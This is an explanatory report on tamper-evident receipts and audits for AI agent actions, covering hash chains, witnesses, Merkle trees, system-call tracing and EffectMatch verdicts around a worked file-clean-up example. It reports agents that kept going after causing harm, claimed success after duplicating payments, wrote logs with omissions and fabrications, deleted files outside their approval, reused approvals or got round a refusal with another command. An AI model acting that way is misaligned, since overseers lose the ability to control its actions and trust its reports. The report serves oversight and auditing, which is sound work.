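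The verifier needs the last hash as well as the length, because an edit can leave the length unchanged. Suppose the operator keeps all four receipts but changes 217 to 214 in `r-0193` and recomputes the hashes from that receipt onwards. The length is still 4, but those hashes become 620, 371 and 701, so the verifier finds 701 where she expects 848. If the operator has only added new receipts in the meantime, she recomputes the hashes up to the fourth receipt and still gets 848.

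An outside party that stores such statements is called a witness. A halo-record witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash, so the customer's data stay with the vendor. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* stresses that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer, because the vendor could rewrite the witness's copy along with the log. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds regardless. One commenter on his post thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation runs a witness.

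The statement protects only the receipts that existed when the witness received it. The clean-up ended at 14:31, so if the file server reports to the witness at midnight, the operator has more than nine hours to rewrite the clean-up's receipt unnoticed. More frequent reports shorten this period. An agreed schedule also helps, since the witness will notice if a report doesn't arrive.

#### Outside timestamps

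A timestamping service is an outside party that receives a hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. The usual format follows RFC 3161, an internet specification. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that such a timestamp shows that data existed in a particular form at or before the stated time. An operator that rewrites its September log in October can't obtain a September timestamp for the new version unless the service colludes.

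The timestamp sets only a latest possible time. If the server's clock was wrong and the clean-up ran at nine in the morning, a midnight timestamp would be consistent with both that time and the recorded one. The operator could also have two versions of the log timestamped on the same day, one with `r-0193` and one without, and choose later which to show, because the service signs each hash without comparing it with others.

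Publishing the hash where everybody sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper, prevents this, because a company that wanted to replace the hash would also have to replace the printed copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show its then-current hash printed in the *New York Times*.

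### Merkle trees and witnesses

To check one receipt against the latest hash of a chain, the customer also needs every later receipt. For an early receipt in a log of a million, that means nearly the whole log, much of which might concern other people.

A Merkle tree, which can hide individual fields of a receipt, can also cover a whole log. Each leaf is the hash of one receipt, and the operator signs the root together with the number of receipts. To prove that `r-0193` is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, as it would to disclose a single field.

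The number of levels grows slowly, because each level has half as many hashes as the one below. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 = 1,048,576 receipts. A proof for a log of a million receipts therefore needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million adds one hash.

An inclusion proof shows only that a receipt is in the tree with this root. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach also require a logger to prove that the current log is consistent with the earlier log that others saw. Suppose a witness has stored the root of the first four receipts, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of receipts five to eight. The witness hashes it together with the stored root and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four receipts are unchanged. The witness doesn't need to read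 any of the receipts to check this. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, their system handled more than 1,750 events and more than 8,000 audits per second.

Certificate Transparency applied this design to the web, with public Merkle-tree logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. But the operator of such a log can show different trees to different people, which is called a split view. In the clean-up case, the company could show its insurer a log that includes `r-0193` and show the customer one that doesn't. Both logs would pass every check until somebody compared their roots.

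*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, traces the remedy. The Certificate Transparency specification calls for users to exchange the roots they have seen, but leaves the method for later. Syta and colleagues filled the gap with a group of independent witnesses who sign each root before any user accepts it, and NovaFabric adopts this for its own logs. Applied to the receipts, it could work as follows:

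1. The operator sends each witness the new root, the new length and a proof of consistency with the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and signs the new root only if it extends the old one.
3. The customer accepts a root only if enough witnesses that she trusts have signed it.

The company would now need the help of several witnesses to maintain a second log. The witnesses hold only hashes, however, so if the operator loses or destroys the clean-up receipt, they can show that something is missing but can't restore the receipt.

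### Transparency services and RFC 9943

The closest thing to an agreed standard for tamper-evident receipt logs is SCITT, a supply-chain architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The IETF has reviewed and approved it as a Proposed Standard, unlike the individual drafts on agent receipts. It generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind, although its examples concern software supply chains.

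The architecture centres on a transparency service, which keeps a log for other parties. If the company used one, its recorder would sign the clean-up receipt and submit it, or submit only its hash if the content was sensitive. The service would check the signature, apply its published admission rules, add the submission to the log and return a signed proof of registration. The standard uses "receipt" in a narrower sense, to mean this proof. Anyone could later check the proof offline.

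Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can modify, delete or reorder log entries, that everyone sees the same sequence, and that authorised auditors can repeat the admission checks. They leave the data structure open, so the standard requires a consistent view of the log without requiring witnesses to check it. The standard also doesn't guarantee that entries appear in the order in which their authors signed them. A reviewer therefore can't rely on log positions to tell whether an approval came before a run, and still needs the approval hash inside the execution record.

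Toraman's draft applies the architecture to agents. The receipts form a hash chain, and registration also protects against split views and cutting off the end of the chain.

### Agent Flight Recorder and the cost of protection

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured a system that combines most of these steps. It intercepts each tool call and writes a record that covers, among other things, the proposed action, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. After every 100 records, the software builds a Merkle tree with root M and computes

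R(new) = H(M ‖ R(previous))

so that each batch also depends on all earlier batches. It then publishes R(new), which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and here it does the work of Surety's newspaper.

To test the system, the researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each kind of attack. The table shows how often the verifier detected the tampering. Ordinary logging without hashes detected nothing, and no configuration raised a false alarm.

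| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten because that position was the final event, which has no successor, like `r-0195` in the worked example. The Merkle tree did not miss it because the software had already sealed the last batch. The test's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches; if the last batch had been unfinished, the final event would presumably have been exposed again. The researchers also note that detecting a cut after an intruder has taken over the machine requires copies of the log elsewhere.

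Recording a typical event took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. Sealing each batch of 100 events and signing it for the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, but the agent need not wait for this. Most measurements used invented workloads. Real traces from a coding agent showed a similar pattern but contained only 38 events.

For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimate that publishing to a blockchain would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. At one event per second, an intruder could alter up to 100 seconds of unpublished records. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

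The study doesn't test a blockchain against a timestamping or transparency service. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that either service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both sides have agreed to use it. A blockchain would add little for the company and its customer, because they could name a witness in their contract. It is more useful when two organisations fall into a dispute without having agreed on anyone to trust.

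### Actions that never enter the log

None of these steps can reveal an action that the recorder left out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof of this. An omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copy of their latest hash, so both still verify. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

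The documentation of halo-record therefore overstates the witness check by describing it as a verdict on completeness. The check can show that no receipt has disappeared since the operator last contacted the witness, but not that every run produced a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues advise people to reject any statement that lacks proof of registration. That works for someone about to install a software package, but a customer has no statement to reject if an unrecorded script has already deleted her files.

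Writing an opening entry before each run narrows the gap. If the server sends the entry to a witness and waits for a reply before it starts the script, the operator can't later deny that the run began. A commenter on Kuan's post described a similar practice, in which a vendor commits in advance to what it will deliver and the customer checks whether anything is missing. Kuan replied that this catches work that somebody declared and then left out, but not "the thing nobody put on the list". If an employee logged in to the file server and ran `cleanup.sh` by hand, there would be no opening entry, so the witness couldn't detect that a record was missing.

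## How can a receipt establish what a run changed?

A receipt can establish what a run changed only if it includes evidence from software that recorded the changes themselves and shows which places that software covered. The command, the exit code and the agent's own report can't replace this evidence. For the clean-up, either a record of operating system activity or a comparison of the files before and after the run could reveal the three deletions in `/srv/invoices`.

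### What the command and the exit code leave out

The command `cleanup.sh --older-than 30d` doesn't name the files it deletes, which depend on the script's contents, the files' dates and any links in the folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Many different commands can delete the same file, and one command can have different effects depending on its arguments and surroundings. A person who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever that script contains. The agent's own account is also unreliable. In 68% of the cases where the reports showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

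The exit code was 0 because every deletion that the script attempted worked, including the three in `/srv/invoices`.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a reviewer can learn before a run, using 38 pairs of business tasks. The information available beforehand was identical within each pair, but one of the two runs had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed this information and allowed 8 of the 38 pairs, so it let through 8 runs with hidden effects and held back 30 clean ones. A more careful reviewer could have stopped more hidden effects only by holding back equally many more clean runs, since any decision applied to both members of a pair. Checking the results after execution distinguished the two runs in all 38 pairs. *Cordon* (2026), a design that holds back agents' actions until it has checked them, makes the general point that a control can't reliably tell a permitted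 run from a forbidden one if the information it has about both is identical.

A list of the actual changes helps, but somebody still has to judge it. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 tasks with hidden side effects, including a clean-up script that also deleted a project's README and backup files. Without a list, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With a list after each command, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, including a deployment script that deleted the source folder, it accepted the changes as normal. If a receipt compares the changes with what a person approved, it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

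### Where the evidence can come from

#### Operating-system tracing

To delete a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). A recorder that monitors system calls can log each deletion, regardless of the command or programming language used.

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is such a recorder, built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It follows every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, so it can attribute a file change to the agent. A log inside the agent's software can't trace what happens once the agent runs a shell command. AgentSight slowed three coding jobs, each run three times, by an average of 2.9%.

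On the file server, a recorder like this would log 217 deletions by `cleanup.sh`. It would also have to log where each file was actually stored. The script reaches the invoices through the directory link, so its requests may use paths beginning with `/srv/exports`. If the recorder copied those paths without following the link, the receipt would list all 217 deletions under the approved folder.

Following the agent's processes misses work that the agent hands to an unrelated process. If the script had scheduled more deletions for midnight, the server's scheduler would have carried them out, and the agent didn't start the scheduler. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels files and network connections as well as processes, so the work can still be linked to the agent after the handover. Its case studies traced attacks of this kind back to the agent, with an average overhead below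 8%.

Tracers can also lose events. In Linux's built-in audit system, the kernel puts records into a buffer that a separate program empties, and the buffer overflows if system calls arrive faster than that program can work (*Ellipsis*, 2022). With another common tracing method, new events silently overwrite old ones (*WOOTdroid*, 2026). *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses in five open-source systems under heavy loads, such as writing 50,000 files. The four that arrange events into a graph of causes lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events; it lost none and used 12% more processor time in the file test.

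A receipt needs only a list of changes, so a plain stream is enough. Deleting 217 files is a much lighter load than these tests, although a busy server would also send the recorder events from many other programs. The recorder should therefore count lost events and include the count in the receipt. Without that count, a reader can't distinguish a gap in the record from a period in which nothing happened.

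Some entries in a trace may be false. The kernel can refuse a request after the recorder has logged it, for instance because the account lacks permission, so the recorder must log the result too. A malicious program can also change a file name in memory after the recorder has read it but before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take arguments that allow this. They favour recording at the kernel's security checks, which come after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments.

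#### Comparing files before and after

A recorder can instead compare snapshots of the files taken before and after the run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that uses Git, a version-control program, to save the project's state at every step that modifies files. OpenDev needs these snapshots because the log of its own file operations doesn't include changes made by shell commands.

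For the clean-up, both snapshots would have to include `/srv/invoices`. A recorder that compared only the approved folder would find 214 deletions but detect no problem. Git has a similar limit, as Zhong and colleagues point out. It tracks selected files in one project folder, skips files the user has told it to ignore, and keeps its history where the agent can delete it.

Two snapshots don't show who made a change. The clean-up took 12 seconds, and if a colleague had deleted a fourth invoice in that time, the comparison would have shown four missing invoices but not which one she deleted. The snapshots also miss files that the script only read, and any change that was undone before the second snapshot.

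Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, solves the problem of attribution by running the agent's commands on a separate view of the disk. It writes a journal entry for each deletion and applies the commands' changes to the real files only if the user agrees. For the clean-up, its list of changes would include the deletion of the three invoices, which would still be on the disk until the user agreed. YoloFS records only file changes, so it would not show that a command had also changed something on a remote service.

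A trace and a before-and-after comparison can be used to check each other. If the comparison shows 217 missing files and the trace contains 217 deletions by the script, the recorder probably lost no relevant events. Zhang and colleagues do this for databases by comparing changes in the data with a separate record of the writes.

#### Database triggers

That record of writes comes from triggers, the same mechanism that causes the unapproved notification in the invoice example. The operator installs a recording trigger on each table it wants to cover. Whenever a row changes, whether through the agent's command or another trigger, the recording trigger writes an audit entry with the table, the kind of change and an identifier for the run.

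A table without a recording trigger produces no entries. Databases can postpone some triggers until the end of a transaction, so Zhang and colleagues force these to run before collecting the evidence. Sequences, the counters that number new rows, don't return to their old value when a transaction fails, so the researchers treat them separately. The recording triggers don't cover writes that a database function makes to another database or signals it sends to an outside program.

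#### Reading back from a remote service

If the change happens on someone else's server, the operator usually can't trace the system or install triggers, but can ask the service for the current state. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GitHub, which hosts software projects. After each change to an issue (a task or bug report), their software fetched the issue's title, text, status, labels and assignees. It detected all 40 cases in which the experimenters had changed the title by another route. But it couldn't tell who had changed the title, and it would have missed any effect outside those five fields, such as an email to a customer.

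The answer may also be out of date, because some services take seconds or minutes to show a change.

| Evidence | What it can miss | Would it reveal the 3 invoice deletions? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tracing | Lost events, work handed to an unrelated process, effects on remote services | Yes, if it covers `/srv/invoices` and records where each file really was |
| Before-and-after comparison | Files outside the snapshots, reversed changes, who made a change | Yes, if both snapshots cover `/srv/invoices`, but not that the script deleted them |
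| Database triggers | Tables without a recording trigger, files, outside services | No |
| Reading back remote state | Fields that nobody requested, recent changes, who made a change | No, because the files are on the company's own server |

### Approved and observed outcomes

EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues' system from September 2026, turns evidence like this into one of three verdicts. It starts from a profile, which is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as a change and how much detail to compare. A profile might compare only the number of writes to each table, or every value as well. It might count each write or only the net difference, so a run that changes a value and then changes it back could count as two changes or none.

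The **approved outcome**, A, is the multiset of changes that the approver accepts for this run. Repeats count in a multiset, so two identical payments differ from one. The **observed outcome**, E, is the collection of changes that the evidence attributes to the run, in the same format.

E covers only the resources and channels inside the **observation boundary**. Before the run, EffectMatch checks each route by which the agent's account could make a lasting change or send something out. The run doesn't start unless EffectMatch can either observe or block every one of these routes.

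E is **complete** if it includes every change that the run made inside the boundary, keeps the details and repeats that the profile requires, and attributes each change to this run. Finding many changes doesn't make E complete. The verdicts are then:

- **exact**, if E is complete and E = A
- **diverged**, if E is complete and E ≠ A
- **indeterminate**, if nobody has established that E is complete

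For the clean-up, A would contain 214 deletions in `/srv/exports`, and E would contain those and three more. If the recorder lost no events under `/srv`, the verdict for that boundary is "diverged". Even if the run had not deleted the invoices, the receipt's signer could have claimed "exact" only for files under `/srv`.

Writing A takes more work than writing the manifest. Somebody has to turn "older than 30 days" into a list of files, and software that followed the directory link while making the list would put the three invoices into A. The list can also become outdated. A file that turned 30 days old between the approval at 14:02 and the run at 14:31 would appear in E but not in A. EffectMatch handles such changes by tying each approval to a particular state of the data and rejecting the approval if that state has changed.

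Under these definitions, a known breach can still get the verdict "indeterminate". Suppose the recorder lost some events but did record the script deleting the three invoices. E is incomplete, so the verdict can't be "diverged", although the script certainly exceeded its approval. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), a design for agents that operate engineering software, instead gives the verdict "fail" for a confirmed violation even if other evidence is missing, and uses "unknown" only when no violation is confirmed. It also checks each required effect directly, because a file can change without changing in the right way. A receipt that uses EffectMatch's verdicts should therefore also list the touched resources, so that a reader can see that the invoices were deleted even when the verdict is "indeterminate".

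### Invoice 4711, step by step

In the invoice example, the application approves one change:

A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

EffectMatch ties this approval to the current data and to a single run. It then checks the database's configuration and confirms that the invoice table, the notification table and the trigger between them are all inside the observation boundary. The approval doesn't mention the notification table, but the table has to be inside the boundary because otherwise the extra row would go unnoticed.

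The agent's command runs in an open transaction, so its changes are provisional. The database reports success. The audit entries show two writes:

E = A + {insert notification for invoice 4711}

E is complete and has one extra element, so the verdict is "diverged". EffectMatch cancels both writes, which leaves the invoice pending and the notification table empty. It then saves the rejection in a journal. Later programs must check the journal before doing anything that depends on the payment, so they don't act on the database's report of success.

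The receipt has to record both the verdict and what happened to the changes. "Diverged" on its own could mean either that the system stopped an unapproved notification or that a customer has already received it.

### What the backend allows a signer to claim

Many remote services, unlike databases, can't hold changes back for inspection, so Zhang and colleagues put each backend into one of three classes.

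| Class | What EffectMatch controls | What the signer of a receipt can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable, such as a database transaction or a staged file replacement | It inspects the changes before they become permanent, then makes the same changes permanent or discards them | After a mismatch, that the system discarded the changes. After a confirmed commit, that the outcome was exact |
| Mediated, a remote service that only EffectMatch has the credentials to use | It builds the request from the approval, prevents duplicates and reads back the result | That the request matched the approval. The verdict on the outcome depends on the evidence from the service |
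| Opaque, any other outside service | It restricts requests that pass through it and inspects whatever evidence is available afterwards | Any of the three verdicts, but indeterminate whenever the service supplies too little evidence |

Even a promotable backend can produce an indeterminate verdict. If the connection fails just after EffectMatch sends the database a commit command, EffectMatch may be unable to determine whether the commit happened. With mediated and opaque services, a "diverged" verdict comes too late to prevent the change. EffectMatch can only stop later steps that depend on the change, and reversing it requires a new approval.

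The clean-up deleted live files, so a recorder could only report the deletions afterwards. The same script would presumably be promotable on a file system such as YoloFS, which holds deletions back.

### How EffectMatch performed in tests

Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparisons on public test tasks and repeated every case three times. For three database tasks and twelve business tasks, they wrote the approved outcomes themselves before execution, using the request, the initial data and the business rules. For example, one customer wanted to cancel the part of an order that hadn't shipped. The approved outcome was to cancel a phone case, refund 35 and leave the delivered phone alone. EffectMatch rejected a faulty version in which they had changed the refund to 36.

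For a larger set of 206 business tasks, the approved outcome was the saved result of an earlier clean run. This tests whether the comparison works once someone has supplied the correct outcome, but not whether anyone can write it in advance.

The researchers compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with one other safeguard for each type of task. For the database tasks, the other safeguard was AgentSpec, which checks each command against rules. For the business tasks, it was a program that discarded all changes if any tool reported an error. The table shows how often each method saved an incorrect result.

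| Tasks and fault | Direct execution | Other safeguard | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks, hidden extra write | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 database tasks, missing row | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 database tasks, altered value | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks, omitted write | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 business tasks, repeated write | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
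| 12 business tasks, altered value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 business tasks, extra field changed | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks, omitted write | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| 206 business tasks, repeated write | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

AgentSpec failed because the faults came from triggers and never appeared in the command. It rejected all nine commands that contained an unapproved write.

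Repeating a write was a fault that often did no harm because the data still ended up as approved, and EffectMatch accepted those runs because it checked the result. The program that watched for errors discarded 12 acceptable results among the repeated writes in the twelve business tasks. EffectMatch also kept all 618 clean runs on the larger set, while the error-watching program failed to reach the right final state in 21 of them because an agent had met an error and recovered from it.

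The zeros in the last column are not very surprising, because once the approved outcome is right and the evidence is complete, a simple equality test can find a mismatch. When the researchers switched off that test, the system accepted all 27 faulty database results and all 117 faulty results in the twelve business tasks. When they left an extra write out of E, the system accepted it in all 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject the extra write, given the same approved outcome and evidence. EffectMatch adds a way to obtain both and tie them to one run.

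The researchers also tested live agents, which chose their own tool calls. Three agent set-ups each performed six business tasks three times, with and without EffectMatch, for a total of 108 runs. Every agent reached the correct result, so this experiment shows that the checks can fit into normal work but not that they catch an agent's real mistakes. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the correct result wasn't saved at first because the agent never called the final step. They changed the software to take that step automatically, and all three reruns succeeded.

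The checks add little time in absolute terms. Across 18 business tasks, the median run took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but the median added time was 1.08 milliseconds. For a database operation with five changes, checking the boundary raised the median time from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds. These figures exclude the model's running time and the delay of a remote service.

The researchers injected every fault, so the results don't show how often such faults occur. They chose the twelve business tasks because each request made the right result clear without further questions. They implemented three of the 21 available database tasks. Even in one of those, the instructions implied nine employees but the last sentence gave the number as ten, and the researchers had to decide on nine. An ordinary approver would face such choices with every request.

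The database set-up was also restrictive. The operator had to register the tables, triggers and functions in advance, limit the agent's account and block network routes from outside the database. Administrators had to leave certain settings unchanged during a run. EffectMatch might refuse to start most runs on an old database full of undocumented functions.

### When the response is lost

If an agent sends a request to pay invoice 4711 to a remote payment service and gets no response, the payment may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded with the response lost. Asking the service whether the payment exists might not show which of these happened. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains that if the service is slow to show new payments, the answer "not found" is consistent with all three.

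The execution record should then give the exit state as "unknown". "Error" would suggest that no money moved, which might lead an agent or employee to pay again. "Time-out" is also misleading if the recorder merely stopped waiting, since the service may still be working. The exit state can be more definite if the recorder can establish that the request never left the server. EffectMatch treats this as a rejection, and uses "indeterminate" only if the request may have gone out.

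The exit state and the verdict can differ. The clean-up exited successfully but diverged from its approval. A payment could end with an unknown exit state and later get the verdict "exact" if the service's own records show that it made the approved payment once.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking before a retry can't prevent all duplicates. Until a payment appears, the agent can't tell whether the first request failed or is just slow. An agent that always retries a failed payment within a time T will therefore also retry a slow one. With a reading delay of λ, every payment that takes longer than T + λ to go through will be duplicated. For example, if T is 10 minutes and λ is 2 minutes, the supplier gets paid twice when the first payment takes 13 minutes.

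The agent can wait safely only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. If that maximum is Δ, the agent waits for Δ + λ and then checks. Few services publish such a limit.

An idempotency key lets the service prevent retries from duplicating an action. The agent sends the same key with the original request and every retry, and the service executes each key at most once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as a hash of the agent's identifier, the kind of action, its content and a time period. The paper accepts that, without a key, its check before each retry leaves a small window for duplicates. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original request ended without effect and can't succeed later.

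Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When the response was lost but a check could find the completed action, the leading models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, they created duplicates in 56%. Liu and colleagues report from Li's results that GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated late requests in 65% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 25%. Offering a key for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key or changed it. The agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, which is another reason not to base the exit state on the agent's account.

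If somebody later finds out what happened, the operator should add a new entry with the evidence and leave the "unknown" entry in place. A reader can then see what the operator knew when it decided whether to pay again.

An unknown result can block the next step even when nothing went wrong. In one test, Zhang and colleagues stopped the program after it had saved the correct result but before it had recorded the verdict. All 90 runs left the right data behind, but EffectMatch held back the next step in every one because a program that started later had no record that it was safe to continue.

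## How does a reviewer check that the run matched the approval?

To check a log of receipts, a reviewer pairs every run with its approval, compares what the person approved with what ran, and compares the approved effects with the recorded ones. The clean-up matches its approval in everything except its effects. The reviewer also has to look for unpaired runs and approvals, because a log of valid receipts can still include a run that nobody approved.

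### The review step by step

The reviewer should decide what would count as a pass before opening the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* defines an auditable claim as one that specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves everything the agent deletes" specifies none of these. A better version would be "every file that `file-agent-2` deleted on `fs-01` in September 2026 fell within an approval given before the deletion", with a list of the records needed to check it.

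She then works through the log:

1. Verify the signatures, the hash links and the latest hash that a witness holds.
2. For each execution record, find the approval record whose hash it contains. Set aside any run without an approval, and any approval without exactly one run.
3. Compare the hash of the approved program with the artifact hash, and the approved arguments with those recorded.
4. Check that the decision was "approved", that it came before the run and had not expired, and that the approver had the authority to make it.
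5. Compare the approved effects with the touched resources.
6. Give each run a verdict: exact, diverged or indeterminate.
7. Take a record of changes that the agent doesn't write, such as the file list from a nightly backup, and look for changes that no receipt covers.

The receipt names `staff-118` as the approver but does not list what `staff-118` could approve. To check that, the reviewer needs the list of approvers from the day of the approval, which is kept outside the log. A reviewer who used today's list could wrongly clear someone who gained the authority later or fault someone who had it then but has since changed jobs.

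*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) objects to using "verified" as a label on its own. A report should also state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent, and what rule they used to decide when to stop.

### The clean-up under review

| Check | Approved | Recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval hash | `ap-0412`, which hashes to `91fd...6ab3` | `91fd...6ab3` | Match |
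| Script | `2e77...b95c` | `2e77...b95c` | Match |
| Arguments | `--older-than 30d` | `--older-than 30d` | Match |
| Order | Decision at 14:02:41 | Start at 14:31:07 | Approval came first |
| Authority | `staff-118` | On the list of approvers for 14 September | Match |
| Effects | Deletions in `/srv/exports` | 214 deletions there and 3 in `/srv/invoices` | Mismatch |

The verdict is "diverged", for everything under `/srv`. A reviewer who stopped after the authority check would have passed the run.

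The reviewer also needs to check the 214 deletions in the approved folder, because the person agreed to delete files more than 30 days old, and a folder name can't show a file's age. She would have to get the list of deleted files, check it against `file_list_hash`, and look up each file's date in a record from before the run. If nobody kept the dates, she can confirm that the script deleted these files from the right folder, but not that they were old enough.

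### Runs and approvals that do not pair off

Suppose the rest of the week's log looks like this:

| Approval | Decision | Runs that contain its hash | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ap-0411` | Approved | `r-0192` | One to one |
| `ap-0412` | Approved | `r-0193` | One to one, but the effects differ |
| `ap-0413` | Approved | None | Approval never used |
| `ap-0414` | Approved | `r-0194`, `r-0195` | One approval used twice |
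| `ap-0415` | Refused | `r-0196` | Refused action ran |
| None | | `r-0197` | Orphan run |

An orphan run such as `r-0197` is a run for which no valid approval can be found. The missing approval proves a violation only if the store of approvals is complete for the relevant period. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of an invented firm that requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each external email on a separate authorization server. In one case, the agent emails a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The server's log is complete and holds no approval, so the email broke the policy. The click doesn't count as approval because it was recorded by the agent's own interface, not the server. In another case, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. An approval may have existed, so the verdict is "undecidable"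 and the lost log is a separate finding.

An unused approval is usually harmless. The agent may have changed its plan, or the software may have crashed before it wrote an opening entry. But an approval that is still valid could authorise a later run that nobody remembers agreeing to, so the reviewer should check that `ap-0413` has expired or that somebody withdrew it. She should also compare it with the orphan run. If the action in `r-0197` matches the manifest behind `ap-0413`, the recorder may have failed to write the link. She should report that as a possible explanation but still list the run as an orphan, because a run that skipped the approval step would leave the same records.

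`ap-0414` has two runs, which deleted 31 and 104 files. Only the first was approved. Both runs used the same script and arguments, but more files could have passed the age limit by the second run. The second run may have been a retry after a lost response, or the agent may have reused the old approval to avoid asking again. The start times and exit states help distinguish these two cases. Schrock's proposal and EffectMatch prevent this by letting each approval authorise only one run.

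With `ap-0415`, the person refused but the action ran anyway. The reviewer can see this only because the log includes refusals. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* therefore has testers confirm that a system issues valid receipts for denied and postponed actions as well as allowed ones. An agent can also get round a refusal by deleting the same files with a different command, perhaps under another approval. No run would then contain the hash of `ap-0415`, so the reviewer would have to search the touched resources for the files named in the refused manifest.

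### Standing permissions

Many approval prompts offer a choice such as "always allow". A person who picks it approves future runs without seeing them, so there is no list of approved changes to compare with the result. The reviewer can only test whether the changes stayed inside the permitted scope. If S is the set of all changes that the permission covers and E is the set of observed changes, an ordinary approval requires E = A, where A is the approved outcome, and a standing permission requires

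E ⊆ S

which means that every observed change is in S.

This is a much weaker test. Suppose the person had chosen "always allow deletions in `/srv/exports`". A run would pass whether it emptied the folder or deleted nothing. The three invoices would still fail, because they are outside S. A run that passes should get a verdict such as "within scope", since "exact" would suggest that somebody had agreed to those particular changes.

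The test also applies to only one run at a time. Forty runs that each delete a tenth of the remaining files would all pass, and together they would leave about 1.5% of the files. If the person meant to limit total deletions, the permission has to include that limit, and the reviewer has to add up the deletions from all the runs.

Many runs under a standing approval will have the same approval hash in their receipts. The approval record needs a field that marks the approval as standing, or the reviewer would report every run after the first as a reuse. She also needs the dates on which the permission began and ended. If the approver withdrew it on Thursday, Wednesday's runs remain valid.

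Asking for separate approval of each action would avoid these problems, but *Auditable Claims* warns that people may then approve out of habit. It suggests batch approval as a compromise. In the invented firm, one approval can list several documents for one recipient, and the reviewer can check each email against that list. Similarly, the clean-up approval could list the files to delete, which would allow the stricter test.

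### From single runs to a claim about the log

The operator will usually want to make a claim about all its runs, such as that a person approved every deletion in September. One bad run disproves such a claim. `r-0193` shows three deletions outside the approved folder, and if no other approval covers them, the claim is false even if the operator has lost every other receipt. *Auditable Claims* proves this in general, assuming that the operator may leave actions out of its log but never invents them, that records kept by others are accurate, and that the approval log is complete.

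Supporting the claim is harder because the reviewer has to rule out unlogged deletions, which signatures and hash links can't reveal.

The procedure therefore ends with the reviewer comparing the log against an outside record, the backup list. The reviewer checks that each deletion in the log matches a file missing from the list, which confirms that the recorded deletions happened. The reviewer also checks that every missing file has a deletion in the log, which tests whether the log is complete.

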